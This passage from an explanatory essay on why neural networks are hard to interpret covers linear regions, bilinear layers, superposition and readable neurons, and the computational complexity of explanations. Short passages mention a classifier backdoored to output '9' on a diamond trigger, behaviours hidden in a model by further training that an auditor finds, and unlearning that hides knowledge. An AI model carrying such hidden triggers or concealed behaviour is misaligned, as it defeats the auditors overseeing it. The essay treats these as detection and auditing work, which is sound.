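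| Input | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| x between −1.16 and 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| x between 0.11 and 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| x between 0.32 and 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This table explains the network well. Squaring is symmetric around zero, but the borders are not, so Aytekin concludes that the network failed to learn the symmetry. The last line also shows that the network is inaccurate outside its training range, since it outputs 11.05 instead of 16 at x = 4.

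The method stops being useful as networks grow. The tree has one level for each hidden neuron and up to 2<sup>n</sup> leaves for n neurons, so a network with 64 neurons in its first layer can produce more than 18 quintillion branches. Aytekin calls this intractable. He suggests removing impossible branches, and perhaps also those that no training example reaches. Removing the latter is risky for an auditor, because unfamiliar inputs are often the ones that cause trouble. The tests also become hard to read. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, but each test here compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold, and the weights for later neurons differ from branch to branch. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee describe the same imbalance in size from the other direction, showing that M neurons are enough to represent a tree of this kind with 2<sup>M</sup>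 leaves.

Translating a network into a supposedly interpretable type of model, such as a decision tree, can make it less interpretable. For example, an additive network with 20 features, each feeding its own ReLU neuron, can be read from 20 graphs with one bend each. The equivalent tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, because each feature can fall on either side of its bend whatever the values of the others, and every combination needs its own leaf.

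### How many linear regions networks have

Montúfar and colleagues show that a network with N hidden ReLU neurons can have at most 2<sup>N</sup> linear regions, because each region corresponds to a pattern of active neurons. How close a network can get to this limit depends on how its neurons are arranged. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so 20 neurons give at most 21 regions.

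Deeper networks can produce many more linear pieces because each layer can fold its input, as Montúfar and colleagues put it. The XOR network folds the sum s at 1, so 0.8 and 1.2 both give 0.8. Doubling its output and feeding that into a second copy as the new s makes the result rise and fall twice between s = 0 and s = 2 instead of once. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten copies, with 20 neurons in total, have 512 peaks and 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 2. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a general version in which L layers of n neurons produce n<sup>L</sup> regions, so five layers of four neurons also produce 1,024.

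These examples need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the weights of a similar sawtooth function, which destroyed most of the teeth. They then counted the regions that a straight line crosses in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The count was close to the number of neurons before training and stayed close throughout, although all the networks ended with an accuracy between 95% and 98%. In a second paper that year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, they counted the regions that a plane crosses. This count was roughly half the square of the number of neurons and hardly depended on depth. For 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with a general upper limit of 2<sup>60</sup>.

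Other design choices can also affect the number of linear regions. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared small networks, all with five hidden layers of four neurons each. The networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer, had more regions than those without, both before training and at every stage of it.

Real networks therefore have far fewer linear regions than they could, but this helps only some of the people trying to interpret them. Someone who varies one feature to see how the output changes is moving along a line and meets a manageable number of bends, but an auditor has to consider every direction. The digit images have 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem in the second paper does not reduce the maximum number of regions. With 192 neurons, it allows up to 2<sup>192</sup> regions per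 unit of volume.

Even an accurate count of regions would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a reader may not have to learn each region separately. The ten copies of the XOR network have 1,024 pieces between 0 and 2, but one sentence about repeated folding explains them all. The additive network with 20 bends has over a million regions, which can be explained with 20 graphs.

### Layers that multiply

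Some researchers have tried to keep interactions but make them visible in the weights. In many current language models, a hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer multiplies the two sums without the nonlinear function. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied whether this makes a model easier to interpret from its weights.

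One bilinear neuron can compute XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. If both of its weighted sums are x1 − x2, its output is

(x1 − x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2²

The coefficients form a table, called an interaction matrix, with an entry for every pair of inputs:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |

The layer is nonlinear and consists only of pairwise terms, yet the table describes it completely for every input. Eigendecomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, then splits the table into patterns that do not interact. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that gives its importance. Here only the difference x1 − x2 matters, because the sum x1 + x2 has an eigenvalue of 0.

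In practice, the tables are far larger. Pearce and colleagues' image classifiers had 512 patterns for each digit, but most had eigenvalues near zero, and keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two most important patterns responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. The patterns also showed that some models trained without added noise had learned to rely on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used this to build a disturbance by hand, without running the model, that made it misclassify digits. This is good evidence that the patterns describe what the model uses.

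The results for language models are weaker. In a small model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a mechanism that makes positive words more likely after "not" when the context is negative. They acknowledge that they picked this example because it was clear. To choose which outputs to examine, they also needed learned features from a separate tool, which depends on a sample of text. How simple the layer looks depends partly on this tool. Training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation between its features and approximations using two patterns from 0.17 to 0.59, although its usual quality scores barely changed.

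Leaving out the nonlinear function reduces performance only slightly. At the same amount of training data, the bilinear language model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated design common in current models. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. Gradually removing the nonlinear function from an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters raised its loss by about 0.05.

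Stacking layers is the larger problem. One bilinear layer contains products of two inputs, two layers contain products of four, and ten contain products of up to 1,024. Writing out every interaction becomes as hopeless as it was for the million combinations of 20 features, so the tables explain single layers better than whole networks.

Several later projects each address one of these drawbacks. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new nonlinear function meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the readable weight structure. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) replaced the nonlinear function in attention as well, and the resulting models, with around 500 million parameters, needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs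 estimates that the new versions are between 15% worse and 10% better. They did much worse in earlier tests with smaller models, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids writing out the products of a deep network by working through the layers one at a time. Its method calculates how similar two such networks are on all inputs, using only the weights. In one test, the researchers trained an image classifier to output "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparing outputs on normal images missed the change, but the similarity score detected it and traced it to the digit 9. An auditor could use the score to find out that a network has changed, and for which output, but it does not explain what either version does.

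None of this applies directly to the language models most people use. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, reports that deployed models still use layers with the nonlinear function by default, and that no equivalent table exists for those layers. It adds that a bilinear version must be trained from scratch, although the conversion by Pearce and colleagues suggests a way that takes less computation.

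### The same ReLUs with and without interactions

Bilinear layers change the kind of nonlinearity and the visibility of the interactions together. Two imaginary ReLU networks separate nonlinearity from interactions more cleanly. Both have 1,000 input features, one hidden layer and about three million parameters:

- In the additive network, each feature has 1,000 neurons to itself. Each neuron has one incoming weight, a bias and one outgoing weight, for a total of 3,000,001 parameters with the output bias.
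- In the mixed network, 3,000 neurons each read all 1,000 features, for a total of 3,006,001 parameters.

The additive network has 333 times as many nonlinear units (ReLUs) as the mixed network, but 1,000 curves, one for each feature, can represent it. A reader can look up what any change in income does to the output without knowing anything else about the applicant. In the mixed network, the effect of that change may depend on the other 999 features. If training has found a short rule, such as XOR or parity, someone might still discover it. Otherwise, the mixed network has nothing equivalent to the additive network's curves.

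Nonlinearity is still necessary for the difficulty, because without its ReLUs the mixed network would reduce to 1,000 coefficients. Nonlinearity makes a network hard to read when its neurons combine many features, which creates many interactions that no short rule describes. Adding layers can make this worse, since later neurons combine quantities that already contain interactions, but the mixed network has the problem with only one hidden layer. Søgaard might reply that a large number of interactions is another kind of size. That would be a reasonable use of the word, but this kind of size is different from the number of parameters, which is almost the same in both networks.

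## Whether the units inside a network have readable meanings

The fourth candidate explanation for why neural networks are hard to interpret is that nobody defined what their hidden units stand for. Gradient descent sets the units' weights only to reduce the error. The mixed network would be easier to follow if each of its 3,000 hidden neurons stood for something a person recognizes, such as "unsteady income". An auditor could then ask how unsteady income affects a score without tracing 1,000 columns of data.

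### Variables without a definition

Søgaard calls this property instrumentality and finds that it is not sufficient for opacity. He points out that scientists often use latent variables, which they infer from measurements instead of measuring directly. For example, a psychologist may find that one underlying quantity accounts for most of the differences between people's scores on ten reading and vocabulary tests, and only afterwards name it "verbal ability". Søgaard considers such variables harmless when each combines only a few inputs.

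A small example supports him. Suppose a hidden neuron in the bank's network outputs

ReLU(2 × missed payments + overdrafts − 3)

Nobody defined this quantity. For a customer with one overdraft, it is 0 if they have missed one payment and 2 if they have missed two. A reader might call it "repeated trouble with payments", but the formula already describes the neuron completely without a name.

A neuron that combines 1,000 inputs also has a formula, but the formula no longer suggests a name. The missing name may not matter. The hidden neurons in the linear network with 3,001,000 weights had no assigned meanings either, and a computer could eliminate them by multiplying the weights together. Neurons without assigned meanings become a problem when a reader needs them to understand the network. In a language model, later neurons combine the outputs of thousands of earlier ones, so researchers have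 to find out by experiment what a neuron responds to and whether that amounts to a meaning.

### More learned features than neurons

Many of these experiments found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

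Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a network has to store three learned features, A, B and C, and gives each a direction in the plane formed by the two neurons' values. The directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds that feature's two numbers to the neurons' values. To read the feature back, a later layer multiplies the neurons' values by the same two numbers, adds the products together, and applies a ReLU.

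| Active features | First neuron | Second neuron | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two are active, each reads as only 0.5, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 0.03% of inputs, so the readings are right about 99% of the time when any feature is active. If each is instead active on half of inputs, the readings are wrong on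 half of all inputs.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Their mixtures are also arbitrary, because rotating all three directions by the same angle would change every neuron's values without changing any reading. If large networks work like this, researchers will learn little by studying neurons one at a time.

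However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes. In one, the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, in a network with two neurons and two features whose values are A and B, one neuron might output A + B and the other A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, because half the sum of the outputs is A and half the difference is B.

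### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It was in InceptionV1, an image classifier (also known as GoogLeNet) that was one of the nine networks Zimmermann and colleagues tested. In the same network, researchers found what looked like a car feature spread over a group of neurons for dogs, and they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer.

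Early results for language models were no better. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two scores from 2023. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used a computer to write and test explanations of neurons, and about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

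Many researchers concluded that they had to untangle a network before they could study it, so they trained separate models, such as sparse autoencoders, to do this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list further reasons for this change: explanations of a neuron varied with the dataset used to find them, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons at once.

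### The image model, reconsidered

Nick Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, helped discover the car feature among the dog neurons and make it a standard example of superposition. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He says no later neuron uses the supposed hidden combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, explains how he reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers used to have an algorithm generate a picture that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures whatever the neuron responded to. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to match more closely how real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what made the neuron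 most negative. By their account, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels make it negative.

The V-shape reading also covers flames and fireboats, which nobody would have predicted from "cats and cars", so it does more than rename the earlier examples. But a general enough label can fit almost any list of examples, and the same team proposed the label and judged how well it fit. A better test would have other people predict the neuron's response to new images from the label alone.

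When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. By this measure, networks with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how readable their neurons are. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

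Superposition should be most visible when a network has too few neurons for the features it represents, and one of Cammarata's experiments tested this. According to Leiphone, he reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connections bypassed the layer. All ten neurons were still interpretable, but each detected a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

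This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but weaker evidence about language models. Curves at ten angles share an obvious category, so the network could save space by representing them less specifically. A language model that has to recall the capital of Peru and the inventor of the telephone cannot merge them into a vaguer fact without losing both.

### One job per pole

Cammarata and his colleagues also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Each neuron multiplies two quantities, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The team counted these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits, they estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, sometimes alongside smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger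 models, including Kimi K3.

He acknowledges that the share of units with one job depends on how closely related two things must be to count as the same job, and on how many weak activations the team includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He suggests treating the 90% as a rough guide to what kind of thing a network is, not a precise measurement.

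Counting poles instead of whole neurons also makes the score more lenient. Suppose two neurons store four features. A makes the first neuron positive and B makes it negative, while C and D do the same to the second. Each pole represents only one feature, but the network has twice as many features as neurons, and A and B would cancel out if they occurred together. A network could therefore score 100% and still have a mild form of superposition. However, a model that stored ten features in each neuron could not score 90%.

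Cammarata explains most neurons that still look polysemantic by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He reports seeing this pattern everywhere he has followed neurons through training.

If he is right, the combinations are not arbitrary, but that doesn't make them readable. Someone who sees only the finished neuron has to guess why "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together. Even someone who knew the first two steps could not have predicted the third, since "diy" could just as well have led to hardware shops. By the standard that Räz took from the philosophy of science, being able to predict what the neuron will respond to next matters more than being able to make sense of its history afterwards.

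### Predicting when a neuron fires

A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that, like Kimi K3, is divided into experts. Cammarata is one of its five authors.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai replied that this figure leaves out the shared expert, a block that is active for every token and that the test left unchanged. When the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. Either way, most activations can be removed with only a small increase in loss, although the number of neurons a model needs per token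 still rises as models grow.

The selectivity of these neurons may also be partly due to the router, the part of the model that decides which experts handle a token. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. For example, a neuron that receives mostly legal text will appear to specialize in law. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Goodfire model and warns that the router in that model depends much less on what the token is.

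Tigges and colleagues asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier parts of the model made a neuron fire and which later parts used its output, then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method can show that the model uses a neuron for the same purpose in two dissimilar texts, which a list of the texts would not reveal. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

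Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also estimated the neuron's activation token by token, for strong activations. The researchers switched the neuron off, substituted the estimates, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The estimates recovered 73% of what was recoverable.
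- It wrote new text designed to activate the neuron, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is impressive because a description that only summarized known examples probably would not produce more extreme ones. The 95% is less informative than it looks, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. Telling Colorado from Utah would be harder. Small error rates also matter more when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly pick 4,995 of the others. The neuron would fire in fewer than 2% of the passages the judge picked.

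The second test is closer to what an auditor needs because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron. By that measure, descriptions of strong activations capture about three quarters of what a neuron does.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which layers read from and add to. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to it, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. So even if a neuron responds to many different inputs, it can contribute only one pattern, or the reverse of that pattern when its activation is negative.

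One example is a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when a text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which an automated description of the inputs omitted.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two figures measure different things. A neuron can have several unrelated triggers and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test, as the "John" neuron does.

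Their result also depends on the J-lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It averages, over many positions in text, how much small changes to the model's internal values would affect its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they propose an improved version of the tool. Such errors could hide a second concept or create a false one. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. The moved outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is evidence against the concern that every layer represents concepts in its own way.

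They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without using any neuron for unrelated purposes. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so even if each neuron represented only one concept, their combinations could distinguish far more than a thousand facts.

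### Where superposition may remain

Older networks may not be as orderly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than its principal components, which are weighted combinations of neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in activity as possible. This is consistent with Cammarata's view that early networks are messy because of their architecture, but it shows that readable neurons are not a general property of neural networks.

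In modern transformers, the residual stream may be in superposition while the MLP neurons, the hidden neurons in the layers between attention layers, are not. Linsefors (2026) argues for this view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, for well-trained models that are close to full capacity. She thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile for a network. She also argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Suppose a model has 50 layers of 20,000 neurons, all of which add to the same 5,000 numbers. A million neurons then share 5,000 dimensions, so most of their contributions have to overlap. Linsefors also mentions that a method for dividing MLP layers into active components found fewer components than neurons, so the layers had no extra components to compress.

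She presents this as her current belief, based partly on her earlier work with toy models. That belief would explain how Tigges and colleagues can find neurons with clear meanings in a model whose layers communicate through a crowded channel.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) links this crowding to the large weights that have no effect in practice. The example of three features in two dimensions shows how such weights can arise even between components with clear meanings. If one neuron writes A into the two-dimensional space and a later neuron reads B from it, multiplying the weights along the way gives a connection of −0.5. This number is a side effect of fitting three features into two dimensions, although it looks like a rule that A suppresses B. It has no effect on the output if A and B never occur together.

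### From readable neurons to a readable network

Cammarata's essay drew both excitement and scepticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

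All three responded before the November studies appeared, and "hunch" is too harsh a word for those studies. Hilton's figure is hard to check because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a network they understand. But it need not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, since a person can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses it. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

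In principle, the way units combine matters a great deal, even when each unit has a clear meaning. The mixed network's 1,000 input features all have clear meanings, but the network is still hard to interpret because the effect of each feature depends on the others. A layer of readable neurons would present the same problem if the next layer combined them without any short rule, as the coin-toss function does with its 20 readable inputs. If facts depend on combinations of neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest, a complete list of what every neuron means would not be enough to identify which facts the model has learned.

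Readable neurons make it easier to look for short rules where they exist. Gao and colleagues could follow the circuit for closing quotation marks partly because one of its neurons clearly represented an opening mark. Arora and colleagues have also traced circuits through the neurons of ordinary language models. An auditor who asks about one behaviour can start from named neurons, which is much better than starting from unlabelled numbers.

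Units with readable meanings have shown useful but limited benefits in practical tests so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their meanings detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training. The neurons also helped show that most methods tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appear to hide it instead.

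testingthewaters suggests a simple standard for such work: an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell a person more than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "Colorado" that fires on a text about Colorado fails this standard, however accurate its label. A neuron that reveals a hidden behaviour before any prompt has triggered it would pass.

The 2026 results weaken the claim that networks are hard to interpret because nobody defined their hidden units. After training, people can apparently work out what many of these units do, at least when the units are strongly active. But for most behaviours of large models, people don't yet know how thousands of units combine to produce an output, and this would still be difficult to work out even if a designer had named every unit in advance.

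## How hard it is to compute an explanation

Someone who knows every weight in a network and what every neuron responds to may still be unable to answer a simple question about one of its decisions. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask for the smallest change that would have got the application approved. A computer could find the answer by trying every possible application, but 100 yes-or-no inputs give about 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and some researchers use it to define interpretability without referring to any particular reader.

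In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. Unlike simulatability, which concerns the work of producing an output by hand, this definition concerns the work of explaining an output that a computer has already produced. Which class ranks higher can depend on the question.

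### Three questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues considered models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and asked three main questions:

- Minimum change: what is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to change to flip the output?
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?
- Counting completions: if only some of the inputs have values, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"?

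For the input (1, 0), the XOR network outputs 1, or "yes". Changing either input flips the output, so the minimum change is one input. Neither input alone guarantees this output, so the only sufficient reason contains both. If x1 is 1 and x2 is left open, one of the two completions gives a "yes".

A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, gives more varied answers. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

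5 × steady job + 3 × owns home + 2 × savings + 1 × existing customer ≥ 6

An applicant who has everything except savings scores 9. Losing the job would reduce the score to 4, so the minimum change is one feature. The job and the home together guarantee a score of at least 8, while no single feature guarantees the 6 needed for approval, so the minimum sufficient reason has two features. If only the job is certain, seven of the eight possible combinations of the other features lead to approval.

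To find the minimum change or the minimum sufficient reason, a computer can sort the features by how much each supports the current decision and work down from the top. This is fast even with thousands of features.

### The complexity classes and what they assume

Complexity theorists group problems into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
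- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, as when it runs a model once to see whether a proposed change flips the output.
- coNP contains the problems for which the same is true of a "no", as when one counterexample shows that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason.
- Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step.
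- #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

The rankings assume that P, NP, Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> and #P are each strictly harder than the one before. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has settled even whether P differs from NP (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*). If P equalled NP, coNP and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> would also equal P, and these classes would no longer distinguish the model types on any yes-or-no question.

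### Trees, linear classifiers and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared ReLU networks with linear classifiers and with free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may merge and whose paths never test the same feature twice. The table includes a fourth question, whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
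|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams rank above networks on every question. Linear classifiers rank above networks on every question except counting, where the two tie.

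Questions about a network can be hard to answer because networks can encode logical formulas. On inputs of 0 and 1, the second hidden neuron of the XOR network computes "and", and ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". A designer can combine such neurons to represent any logical formula, and nobody knows a fast method that determines, for every formula, whether some input makes it true.

Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier to explain overall, because each is easier on a different question. In a tree, every input reaches exactly one ending, so a computer can count completions by adding up the inputs that reach each "yes". The minimum change is also easy to find. For each ending with the opposite output, the computer counts how many tests on the path the applicant would have to answer differently, then picks the ending with the fewest. A minimum sufficient reason is harder to find because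 it has to rule out all the opposite endings at once. Each feature may rule out only some of them, and choosing the fewest features that together rule out all of them is a classic NP-complete problem.

For a linear classifier, counting completions means counting the combinations of coefficients that reach the threshold. With 100 open features there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, and no known method counts them quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from coefficients with many digits. If they are all whole numbers from 1 to 10, no total exceeds 1,000, and a computer can tally how many combinations produce each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for any linear classifier. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for networks in general, so the tie in the table overstates how hard counting is for linear classifiers.

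### Shallow and deep networks

Shallow and deep networks fall into the same classes, because the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. To distinguish them, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which studies how difficulty depends on one chosen quantity, in this case k, the largest number of inputs that may change. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>k</sup> × n steps on a problem of size n can handle large problems as long as k is small. One that takes n<sup>k</sup> steps becomes too slow at much smaller n.

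The minimum-change problem asks for the fewest input changes that alter a model's output. Its difficulty for networks of different depths can be compared using a hierarchy of complexity classes, whose levels are related to the depth of circuits built from majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. For networks whose weights have few digits, the problem belongs to level 10 when the network has 6 layers, and is at least as hard as every problem in level 11 when it has 36. If level 11 is strictly harder than level 10, the 6-layer networks are more interpretable than the 36-layer ones on this question.

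The result separates networks with 3t + 3 layers from networks with 9t + 27, for any whole number t of at least 1, so the deeper network always has more than three times as many layers. It does not compare 6 layers with 7, or even with 20.

Explanations can be hard to compute even for a network with one hidden layer. Artelt and colleagues scored each proposed change to the input by combining its size with how far the new output is from the desired one. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal score for every ReLU network with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, even if "nearly optimal" allows scores exponentially worse than the best.

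### One decision or every decision

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the comparison to sufficient reasons for a whole model. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output for every possible input. The difficulty of finding the smallest one changes in opposite directions for different model types:

| Model | For one decision | For all decisions |
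|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | NP-complete | P |
| ReLU network | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | P | coNP-complete |

A single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be removed, and an algorithm may have to compare them to find the smallest. Only one such set is sufficient for every input to a model. It contains exactly the features that can ever affect the output, so an algorithm can find it by testing the features one at a time.

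For linear classifiers, even that test is hard. Suppose the bank approves a loan if

10 × steady job + 10 × owns home + 1 × savings ≥ 10

Savings never affect the decision, because the total without them is 0, 10 or 20, and adding 1 never takes it across the threshold. If the threshold were 11, savings would decide the outcome for everyone who has either a job or a home but not both. With a hundred different coefficients, finding out whether any combination falls just short of the threshold is a version of subset-sum, the problem of determining whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. A reader can see from the formula how savings change the score without knowing whether they ever change a decision.

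These results are consistent with the earlier observation that an auditor's request is harder to meet than an applicant's, because the global question here is only which features ever matter. An auditor wants to know much more than that. If every feature matters for at least one input, the answer is just a list of all the features.

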